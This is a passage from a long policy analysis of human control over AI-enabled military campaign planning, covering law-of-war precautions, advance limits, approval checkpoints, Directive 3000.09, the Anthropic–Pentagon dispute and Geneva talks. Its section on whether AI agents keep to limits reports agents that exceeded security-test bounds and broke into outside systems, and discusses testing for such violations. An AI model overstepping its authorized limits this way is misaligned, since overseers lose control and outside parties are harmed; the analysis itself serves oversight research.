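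According to the Lieber Institute's article, people generally stay in the loop when cyber operations are being planned, but their oversight already weakens during target selection, execution and monitoring. Someone would have to notice during those stages that an attack should stop.

### Why air defence is an easier case

Air defence is the strongest example for people who think limits set in advance can be enough. Since 1980 the US Navy has used Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. A missile could sink the ship before anyone gave approval. The crew judge what is flying nearby and how likely an attack is when they switch the gun on, and they can switch it off again.

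States widely accept this because the target's military status depends little on circumstances. A missile flying at a warship is a military target wherever it came from, and destroying it over open sea is unlikely to hurt civilians. The system also protects a small area for a short time. The case for advance limits is weaker when these conditions hold less well. In 2003, Patriot batteries operated in skies full of friendly aircraft, and their classification rules led to three deaths.

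The Israeli Harpy NG, a drone that Jensen mentions, is a harder case. It can circle for up to nine hours over an area people have chosen and attack radars that match set parameters. An enemy military radar remains a military target throughout, but an ambulance could park next to it in the eighth hour of the flight.

Applying these rules is even harder during a campaign because circumstances change. A warehouse is a military target only while the enemy uses it for a military purpose, and a launcher stored there could be moved at any time. The advantage from a strike also depends on the rest of the campaign. While the minesweepers are in the channel, destroying one launcher may save a ship and its crew. Two days after they have left, destroying the same launcher may matter much less, so civilian deaths that would have been proportionate earlier could now be excessive.

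Parts of a campaign can still resemble air defence. A commander could probably give lawful advance approval for shooting down missiles or destroying mines in a closed channel, within a set time and area. Giving the same approval for attacks on buildings in a town would require the commander to foresee circumstances that people usually have to check on the day of the attack.

### The reasonable commander

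Courts judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops devastate northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. A tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on the charge over this destruction because he had honestly judged it necessary. In the later case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances" could have expected if they made reasonable use of the available information.

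AI changes the information available to the people who plan and approve attacks. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, a study for Danish defence officials, expect AI to lead people to demand more certainty in targeting decisions. It may also give analysts more recommendations than they can handle, and commanders may be unable to find out why the software made a particular recommendation. Trabucco and Larsen conclude that a commander with reasonable doubts about a system must stop relying on it, even if superiors have ordered its use. They want Danish commanders to receive information about each system's training, testing and risks, because nobody can reasonably trust a tool without knowing how often it fails.

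If one name in ten on a list is wrong, as intelligence officers claimed about Lavender, a commander who knows this has some doubt about every name. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no percentage for how much doubt is enough. The commander could still act reasonably by having each name checked against independent evidence, but would find it much harder to argue that approving the whole list unchecked was reasonable.

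Time pressure only partly excuses taking fewer precautions. Quéguiner accepts quick procedures with preset criteria for targets that appear suddenly, as long as the procedures leave room for practical precautions. He cites reports that US forces in Iraq in 2003 usually estimated civilian harm well for planned targets but not for sudden ones. A commander who has 90 seconds to decide because a launcher is about to fire has a good reason to hurry, but if the limit comes from the headquarters' own replanning schedule, the commander could have chosen a slower schedule.

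An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by a coalition partner's software. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet explain what standard the commander has to meet. It proposes questions for the legal officer, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and reminds officers that they can say no.

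### Command responsibility

Command responsibility is narrower than the phrase suggests. An ICRC fact sheet describes it as indirect liability, in which commanders answer for a subordinate's unlawful conduct because they failed to act. Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol set out the duties to prevent, punish and report. According to an ICRC guide for military planners, commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that subordinates were going to commit a war crime and did nothing to prevent it.

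Command responsibility is hard to apply to software because a program isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime that its commander should have prevented. The doctrine could apply if an officer knowingly sent drones against civilians and the officer's commander ignored it. But if the software picked the wrong building by itself, prosecutors would have to look at the commander's own part in ordering or allowing the attack.

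Most war crimes also require intent or something close to it. If several people are each a little careless with the same plan, civilians could die without anyone having committed a crime. The legal scholar Laura Dickinson, whose work Jensen discusses, therefore stresses administrative accountability, meaning military inquiries, sanctions short of prosecution, and reforms. These can address faulty procedures as well as individual misconduct. But outsiders can judge an inquiry only if the military publishes it, and the Pentagon has not yet published its inquiry into Minab.

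Quéguiner writes that violating the rules on precautions also makes a state internationally responsible, whether or not a court convicts anyone.

### Does planning software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Lawyers disagree about whether planning software falls into any of these categories, because it doesn't fire anything itself.

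The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska proposes four tests, summarized by Trabucco and Larsen, for deciding whether software needs a legal review. She asks whether it could make it harder for a state to obey the law of war, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it produces intelligence that people can act on directly, and whether it is meant to contribute to harm on the battlefield. Under these tests, a program that ranks launchers and assigns drones to them would probably need a review, while one that only displays a map of the strait probably would not.

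Trabucco and Larsen reply that armed forces already test new software extensively before they buy it, and that this could address many of her concerns. They concede that such software may then get less scrutiny for compliance with the law of war. They suggest adding a legal review designed for AI that isn't a weapon, which would avoid the need to settle what counts as a "method of warfare". States have not reached a consensus.

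Software can also change after its review. The Cove's article proposes that Australia repeat the review when a developer updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. It cites the US government's break with Anthropic in February 2026 as an example of how suddenly a supplier can change. This rule would still miss some important changes that don't alter the model. If, on day two, the coalition's staff doubled the points for destroying a launcher, the same model might start proposing strikes it had previously rejected. A full review after every small adjustment would make the software useless in a war, so the state would have to decide beforehand which changes are large enough to need a new review.

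A thorough review can establish that a headquarters could use the software lawfully, but not whether bombing a particular warehouse on day two is lawful. The duties in Article 57 apply to that strike whatever the reviewers concluded.

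## Can commanders build their judgement into the plan in advance?

If nobody will have time to judge a strike once the campaign is under way, the commander can try to judge it beforehand, while lawyers can still advise. This is the main remedy proposed for the shrinking pause between planning and execution. People would decide in advance what the software may do, and the software could then replan every few minutes within those limits without waiting for approval.

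When people decide in advance, which van Diggelen and colleagues call prior control, they have more time to think but know less about the circumstances the further ahead they decide. With real-time control, they decide as the problem arises, when they can see what is happening but may have only seconds. Van Diggelen's team recommends making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments.

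### Limits on area, time, targets and harm

The simplest limits restrict where, when and what a weapon may attack. Wood (2026), a philosopher, examines them in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*. Some of these limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building. A weapon can also switch itself off an hour after launch.

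Other limits make up for a weapon's known weakness. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that recognizes tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations but can't tell them from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it out only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be driving. They could also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, or load a list of markings that rule out an attack. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, developers are working on target-recognition tools that let operators define both the targets and the "kill box", the area in which the weapon may attack them.

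A limit on expected harm is harder to write because no sensor measures it. The software has to estimate how many people are in a building and how likely a strike is to kill them. Limiting the risk of each strike also doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose the commander forbids any strike with more than a 1 per cent chance of killing a civilian, and the software carries out 100 strikes in a day, each with a 1 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one strike kills a civilian is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The commander therefore also needs to limit the total risk for the day and have the software stop and ask when it reaches that limit.

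Commanders could also limit how fast the software acts. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that human commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace of decisions and actions. AI systems built for speed can fall into escalating cycles of action and reaction. A rule that the software may start no more than three attacks an hour without approval would slow such a cycle, but it would also slow the response if eight launchers appeared at once.

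### Rules of engagement as constraints

Officers write rules of engagement for other people, so someone has to translate them for software. In a program that scores possible plans, a rule can become either a penalty or a constraint. If the staff award 50 points for a destroyed launcher and deduct 10 for each civilian death, the software will accept four deaths to destroy one launcher, because the plan still gains 10 points. With a constraint, the software chooses the highest-scoring plan only from those for which

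h ≤ H

where h is the harm it expects and H is the most the commander will accept. No number of points can then buy a fifth death, or a first one if H is zero.

The constraint is only as reliable as the estimate of h. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, gives the example of a sensor that is 95 per cent confident it has found an enemy truck when it is looking at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. Other rules have no obvious numerical limit. An officer may fire on a boat that shows hostile intent, which she judges from how it moves and whether it answers the radio. The software needs something like a speed limit and a distance limit, and an enemy who learned those limits could stay just within them.

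Rules can also conflict. If a launcher in the port town is aiming at the minesweepers, the software can't both protect the minesweepers and avoid firing into the town. Someone has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, or set the software to refer the choice to a person.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants commanders to express such instructions in ordinary language. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes the unit's planned "orchestrator", which would work above the level of individual vehicles and take instructions about desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities. The software would then translate the rules, which staff would otherwise have to do by hand. A commander who says "Stay clear of the town" might mean 500 metres, but the program might apply 50, so the commander should see the number before the operation starts.

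### Approval points for large changes

No list of limits covers everything, so the software could also pause for human input whenever the plan changes substantially. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, call for mandatory human checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds", but they don't suggest any thresholds. In the strait, a threshold might be the first attack inside a town, the first attack on a new type of target, or any move that would take more than two hours to reverse. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a version in which the machine detects morally sensitive situations and leaves those decisions to a person.

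The software has to compare each change with the last plan a person approved, not with its own previous version. Suppose it must ask before moving the start of the channel by more than 2 kilometres, and it revises the plan every five minutes, moving the start 500 metres in the same direction each time. No single revision reaches the threshold, but after an hour the start is 6 kilometres away. If the software compared each revision with the approved plan, the fifth would trigger a review because the start would have moved 2.5 kilometres.

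Tight triggers bring back the delay that the limits were meant to avoid. Software that replans every 5 minutes produces 288 revisions a day. If each approval takes an officer 20 minutes, she spends about two hours a day on them when 2 per cent of revisions need approval, and about 19 hours when 20 per cent do. Loosening the trigger saves her time but may let through a change such as the launchers' move from the quay to the hospital. The headquarters can reduce the delay by pausing only the part of the plan that needs approval, so that the minesweepers keep working while she considers a strike in the town.

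### Authority that expires

An approval can also expire. Wood's example of a weapon that switches itself off covers a single launch, but a commander could apply the same idea to a whole plan and have the software's authority to attack end every six hours unless someone renews it. Without renewal, the attacks would stop even if nobody had noticed a problem.

How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the facts behind it change. An approval that relies on a hospital's location can last longer, because hospitals usually stay where they are. But if the enemy moves every hour, a six-hour approval covers about six moves that nobody has considered. It can be better to end an approval when a particular event happens than at a set time. For example, authority to attack launchers near the channel could end when the minesweepers leave the water, because destroying a launcher is worth less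 after that.

An officer who has renewed the same authority twenty times may renew it again without reviewing it. The staff could require her to write down what has changed since the last renewal, which would take longer but would make her check. Missile defences would need an exemption, since they have to keep working even when nobody responds to a renewal request.

### Devitt's advance control directives

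Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, would put all these decisions in a document that the commander signs. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would set out what an autonomous system may do while people can't step in because it is too fast, out of contact, or so slow that nobody can keep paying attention.

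Before signing the directive, the commander would work through simulated operations with lawyers, engineers and experienced officers. They would slow down simulations of fast operations, such as defence against a cyberattack, so that people could follow each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as long-range undersea surveillance, to hold people's attention. The directive would describe the system, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It would set out the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and specify which behaviour the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is. It would also cover safety procedures, arrangements for recovering damaged equipment, and records for later review.

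Devitt wants commanders to plan for inaction too. An uncrewed vessel might pass a stranded ship that it can't help without revealing its position, and somebody should decide beforehand whether it should help. She also thinks a commander who received only part of the relevant information can't be fully responsible for the directive, much as a patient's directive is invalid if doctors misled the patient.

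The medical comparison also supplies the best evidence against her idea, as she acknowledges. She reports extensive evidence that care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and conversations beforehand rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. A military directive has the further problem that an enemy looks for gaps in it.

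Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited, so it may be possible to plan acceptable behaviour for some of their functions. Her less controversial examples are narrow: robots that look for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic defence against cyberattacks. A six-day campaign against an enemy who adapts is much closer to the medical cases in which directives fail. She says her chapter only proposes a method and leaves states to work out the legal requirements and operational limits for each system.

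### Synthesized Command and Control

Annett and Giordano want to build the commander's judgement into the software, using a model they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. In September 2025, they still required immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets, and wrote that AI systems could not yet accurately interpret intent. By May 2026, in Breaking Defense, they thought approval at that stage of an attack came too late. They now wanted to translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that would guide every automated decision.

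They explain the weighting with an idea from signal processing. Engineers can split a sound into low frequencies, which vary slowly, and high frequencies, which vary fast, and an equalizer turns each one up or down. Annett and Giordano treat a system's behaviour in the same way. A(f) is how much of the behaviour occurs at each frequency f. The commander's intent and policy limits have low frequencies because they seldom change, while reactions to local events have high ones. W(f) is the weight that each frequency receives, according to the mission, the risk and the conditions. As engineers usually write such a filter, the behaviour that results is

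S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

A weight of 1 leaves slow behaviour unchanged, and a weight of 0.2 reduces a fast reaction to a fifth of its strength.

Using a filter to damp fast changes makes sense for a quantity such as a ship's speed, but it is much less clear what this means for a choice. Suppose the software keeps switching between a northern channel and a southern one 10 kilometres away. The filter would produce a course between them, through water that nobody had planned to clear. It would also let slow changes through, and software that drifted towards riskier targets over several days could do more harm than one sudden reaction.

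The article reports no test of the model, and the weighting is so far only an analogy. It defines S(f) in two ways, as the system's actual behaviour in the text and as "supervisory constraints" in the diagram's caption. According to the caption, influence shifts from supervisors to the machine as conditions become more dynamic, which is when a commander would most want the limits to hold. A headquarters could still use the underlying idea without frequencies, by letting the software change patrol routes every 5 minutes and the target list every few hours, but never the aim of the operation.

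### Five limits and a cargo ship

The strait operation shows that even sensible limits can leave things out. The commander's purpose is to get tankers through, and at 06:00 on day four the commander lets the drones attack within five limits without further approval.

The minesweepers finish clearing the channel that evening. At 02:00 on day five, enemy tugs tow an old cargo ship with two missile launchers on deck into the channel and anchor it across the narrowest and shallowest stretch. The tugs leave, and a drone's camera shows only soldiers on board. The software assigns the drone to attack.

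| Limit | The attack on the ship |
|---|---|
| Area: within 20 kilometres of the strait, outside towns | The ship is in the channel |
| Duration: 24 hours from 06:00 on day four | It is 02:00 on day five |
| Target type: anti-ship missile launchers | The drone aims at a launcher |
| Expected harm: no civilian deaths | Only soldiers are on board |
| Weapon: warheads of 20 kilograms or less | The drone carries 20 kilograms |

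The drone hits the launcher, the missiles on it explode, and the ship sinks across the channel. The enemy wanted the coalition to sink it there. The software has destroyed two launchers without killing a civilian, but no tanker can pass until salvage crews move the wreck.

An officer might have asked what would happen if the ship sank, though at two in the morning she might also have overlooked the question. The commander could now forbid attacks on ships in the channel, but that rule would not cover a launcher the enemy could then put beside the only terminal where the tankers can load.

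Giving the software the purpose as well doesn't help much, because a stated goal is a poor substitute for what the commander wants. If the staff scored plans by the number of tankers that got through by day six, with no penalty for tankers that hit mines, the software might send them before the minesweepers had finished.

A defender of advance limits could reply that the commander should have listed the attacks that were allowed, rather than forbidding some and allowing the rest. The software could then act alone only in situations the staff had rehearsed, such as launchers on open coast, and would have asked about anything new, including the ship. But the launchers on deck could fire while the software waited for an answer, and an enemy who noticed that launchers on ships survived would put more of them on ships.

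### A lawful target in ceasefire talks

The enemy commander in the War on the Rocks essay is a harder case because the software would detect nothing unusual about him. He is responsible for scores of coalition deaths and forces could lawfully kill him, but he is in secret ceasefire talks. The essay argues that no algorithm can settle whether to strike, because a person has to weigh considerations that can't be measured on a common scale and answer for the result.

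A limit set in advance would protect the talks only if somebody had included them in it. The few officials who know about a secret channel are unlikely to be the people who configure the drones, and putting the commander's name on a no-strike list could reveal the secret to everyone who can read the list. A broader rule that the software must always ask before attacking a senior commander would work better, because it covers this man without identifying him and lets an official who knows about the talks refuse. Asking takes time, however, and in the essay's example he is about to leave for an unknown destination.

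If the drones killed him, Wood would probably say they had still been under human control. He argues that a weapon can extend its user's will even when nobody can call it back, as long as the user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to limit it. He compares such a weapon to a thermostat he has set to suit himself. If the room is too cold for a visiting colleague with a medical condition, the thermostat is still under Wood's control, and he made the mistake of not considering the colleague. In his view, control depends on people setting the rules the weapon follows. Wood adds that if the law required a person to control every individual attack, it would also forbid missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

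This is a strong argument about responsibility. The coalition's commander can't blame the drone for sinking the ship. But Wood separates control over a weapon from control over results, and a commander who wants the strait open needs both. Wood says his argument isn't necessarily a case for using such weapons. He also assumes armed forces act in good faith, and excludes systems that keep learning in the field.

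Wood's argument is also harder to apply to campaign software than to a single weapon. He contrasts weapons that extend a person's will with systems that lead people to hand their will over to a machine. His main example of the second is decision-support software, which gives its recommendation first, so that people tend to defer to it even if they make every final choice. A commander who sends a drone to destroy all the armoured vehicles in one grid square has decided what to attack and where. If planning software proposed the square, the targets and the limits, and the commander merely agreed, the drone would be carrying out a decision that the commander hardly made. Wood accepts that good design and training can reduce this risk. Wilcox and Metcalf's advice to think a problem through before consulting the software would also help, if commanders wrote down the purpose and the limits at that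 point.

### Do AI agents keep to limits?

All these proposals depend on the software staying within its authorized limits. Devitt writes that an autonomous system will be unable to deviate from the actions its directive authorizes. That assumption is reasonable for a torpedo but risky for AI agents that work out their own steps. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had exceeded the intended limits of security tests and broken into outside organizations' systems. Those agents weren't running military operations, so the incidents don't show how often campaign software would break a limit, but they make it unsafe to assume that it never would.

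A limit is more reliable if it doesn't depend on the planning software. A drone with fuel for 50 kilometres can't fly 100, regardless of the plan. A separate, simpler program can check each task against a map and block any that falls inside the town, provided the planning software can't alter that program or the map. An instruction in ordinary language is weaker because the planning software interprets it. The most reliable limits are also the crudest, since a small fuel tank keeps a drone away from a distant city but not from the hospital by the quay.

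A team playing the enemy could test whether software stays within its limits by trying to provoke violations in simulation. The team could place launchers just inside and just outside a boundary, feed in false sensor reports and jam the links. Rare violations take many trials to find. If 3,000 trials produce none, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the violation rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, software that revises its plan 288 times a day could break a limit about twice a week. The armed force would also have to repeat the trials whenever the developer changed the model.

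Following the limits perfectly wouldn't have saved the channel, so the limits themselves need testing too. Officers could write limits for a scenario before another team decides what the enemy will do. Afterwards, the commander would review every action that met the limits and mark those a person should have stopped, including the attack on the cargo ship. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as whether people who decide in advance can predict the situation accurately enough and whether they still find the resulting decisions ethically appropriate in hindsight.

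Approval points need a separate test. Testers could hide a few important changes among hundreds of trivial revisions, then count how many of the important ones the software referred to an officer and how many hours the officer spent on the trivial ones. Devitt's comparison with medical care directives suggests also running the same operation with and without a directive to see whether the results differ. By her account, care directives have mostly failed to change results in medicine.

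## Where do governments and their critics want the human decision to be made?

Government policy partly determines whether a commander may rely on limits set in advance. Most policy on military autonomy applies to weapons, such as a drone that picks a target and attacks it. Software that drafts the plan, ranks the launchers and assigns a drone to each usually counts as decision support, which is subject to weaker rules.

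Militaries can fight much of a war with AI that counts as decision support. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that AI helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran in four days. The main US policy on autonomous weapons did not require senior review of the software as long as a person selected each target.

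### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define "appropriate", so officials can expect more judgement for a strike in a town than for shooting down a missile, but they could also accept very little in both cases. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns about such weapons.

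The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets. Most such systems need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defense secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and it does not need this approval. It may still find possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected and choose when to fire.

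In the strait, whether a drone is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how the commander words the approval. A specific target group is a particular set of objects, such as one formation of tanks, not a type of tank. If an officer selects the eight launchers in the warehouses, a drone that attacks them is semi-autonomous. If the commander instead authorizes attacks on any anti-ship launcher within 20 kilometres of the strait, nobody has selected a particular group, so a drone that picks launchers under that approval is autonomous.

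Planning software complicates this. Suppose it finds a launcher and sends the coordinates to a drone, which flies there and attacks. If an officer clicked "accept" first, an operator selected the target, even if he looked at it for only two seconds. If nobody clicked, the software and the drone together selected and attacked a target without an operator. But the directive exempts systems that are not weapon systems, so a headquarters could argue that the software is exempt because it is only a planning tool. The Pentagon's dictionary supports the opposite reading, because it defines a weapon system as a weapon and all the related equipment it needs to be self-sufficient.

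The directive also exempts cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. It therefore does not cover the software's decision to send the minesweepers north at 01:00, which removed most of the commander's later options.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that officials still picture the drone when they read the definition of an autonomous weapon system, although the software that commands the drone increasingly determines what it attacks. Their definition would cover any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. They expect this to include every military agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction, but software that proposes 5,000 targets a day to an officer who accepts them all would still be decision support, because the officer intervenes each time. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous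 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also wants the Pentagon to update its definitions, but not to rewrite them completely.

### American rules that reach planning software

Some American policies do apply to planning software, but they either aren't binding or don't require a human decision. In 2021, a Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including real-time monitoring of systems. For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three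 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the software once it was in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten are a small sample of the more than 300 that the Pentagon is developing.

The Department of War's January 2026 strategy covers planning software directly, since Agent Network is one of its projects. The strategy ranks slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", though this doesn't authorize any strike. It also creates a monthly board that can waive non-statutory requirements, which could include those in Directive 3000.09, although the strategy doesn't mention the directive. Hegseth wants suppliers' newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. The directive requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms change substantially,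 but it has no such rule for planning software. Officers might therefore get new planning software every few months, before they had learned how the old version failed.

The strategy also orders the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts and to use models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military applications. A supplier could then no longer insist on human approval unless the law required it, and lawyers disagree about when it is legally required.

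In April, the military revised its joint targeting manual but didn't publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the changes, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates actions, and predicts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that fast warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The manual also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That doesn't contradict the chapter's forecast, because the official was describing current practice. But the forecast concerns how officers will choose targets, and much of the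 software for that falls outside the directive.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires all AI that national-security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A controllable system is one whose operation and results people can monitor and correct as needed. The requirement covers campaign-planning software as well as drones, but an agency could meet it by having an officer watch the software, without anyone approving its actions beforehand.

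The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' use of human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also worried about the "compressed" timetable. The Pentagon did not appear to have published an update by early December. It may have kept an update private, as it did with the targeting manual. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to American policy.

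Congress has mostly asked for information so far. Laws for the fiscal years 2024 and 2025 require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it changes the directive and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going further with a draft defence bill for 2027 that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The relevant sections concern military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to planning software. A defence secretary can waive the directive but could not waive a statute. However, "appropriate" would be just as vague in a law unless Congress defined it.

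The draft had not become law by early December. In September, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had prioritised adopting AI over governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The most public dispute over these rules has been between the government and Anthropic, a supplier whose model Claude reportedly helped with targeting in the Iran war. According to NDTV, the company insisted that AI isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A developer is well placed to judge whether its models are reliable enough, because it has seen them fail. If Anthropic is right about reliability, a government that ignores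 its warning endangers its own troops as well as civilians.

The government's case is about who has the authority to decide. Voters can remove a president, and a president can dismiss a general, but neither voters nor soldiers chose the company's executives. Commanders also can't plan a campaign around a tool that its supplier might restrict halfway through. The June memorandum therefore requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Bondar and Mande similarly argue that software that coordinates drones should no more belong to a private company than the nuclear arsenal should.

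According to The Cove, an executive order ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for an emergency stay on 8 April. Both rulings were interim and left the main dispute open. In June, the memorandum directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, with exceptions of up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

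Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about the final decision, which is a smaller part of a campaign than their dispute suggests. Anthropic objected to removing people from that decision, and the Pentagon maintains that it keeps them there. Neither position helps an officer who has to make the decision for hundreds of machine-ranked targets in a day.

### Britain, NATO and coalitions

The British defence ministry's rules of November 2024 require "appropriate human oversight", as The Cove reports, and its wider policy promises human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The British rules and the NATO principles apply to AI in defence generally, so they cover planning software that the American directive leaves out. But all three texts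 rely on the word "appropriate", and none sets a minimum time for human review or lists the decisions that a person must make.

In a coalition, the software may determine which standard applies. The Cove warns that Australian commanders in practice follow whatever standard a partner has built into the targeting tool. Suppose British officers in the strait expect to approve every changed target, but the coalition uses American planning software that requires approval only for changes to targets in towns. The British officers would not see the other changes, even if British policy required their approval.

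### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control", which many campaigners consider a stronger safeguard than "appropriate" judgement. In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument (Anews).

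A month later, the treaty's members met in Geneva for a review conference. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The members decide by consensus, so one state can block a measure. They agreed instead that a group of government experts will develop an instrument over two years and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity to begin negotiating one immediately.

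The three opponents have argued in earlier talks that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel have added that such weapons could be more precise than those they replace, so a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of a treaty answer that the existing law is not enough because states interpret it too differently. Brazil's ambassador also complained that the technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

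Even a binding treaty might not cover campaign software. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. But governments have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A definition based on what a drone does alone would leave out software that proposes the same attack to a hurried officer, while one that included all software contributing to an attack would also cover programs that draw maps or calculate fuel. Governments could instead require a person to make a real decision about each target, but inspectors would find that much harder to verify than the number of missiles in a depot.

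### A person approves every strike

Four views on where people should decide lie behind the official wording. Anthropic wants a human to make the final decision to use force, and Pentagon officials describe current practice similarly. People who hold this view can still support using AI earlier in the process. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because his analysts often had to leave information unexamined. David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it, though the "appropriate human judgment" he asks for wouldn't necessarily require a person to approve each strike.

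The best reason to have a person approve every strike is that someone who decides shortly before it has the latest information. She can notice the families on the quay, and she can answer for her decision afterwards. Approving each strike also needn't be too slow. According to Manson, US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. If each review took 20 minutes, five teams working around the clock could review them all.

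Replanning multiplies that work. If each target's location, its surroundings or the weapon assigned to it change twice after the first approval, every strike needs three reviews and the headquarters needs 15 teams. The staff would have to decide which changes cancel an approval, and the software would have to hold each affected strike until an officer answered. Teams would still lose short-lived targets when many appeared at once. The Cove suggests requiring a second officer's approval only for AI-recommended strikes above a certain risk to civilians, so the longest delays would fall on the strikes where a mistake would do the most harm.

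### A person approves the plan and its limits

Devitt and Wood both defend forms of advance control, and the Department of Defense directive includes a version for single weapons. It requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing.

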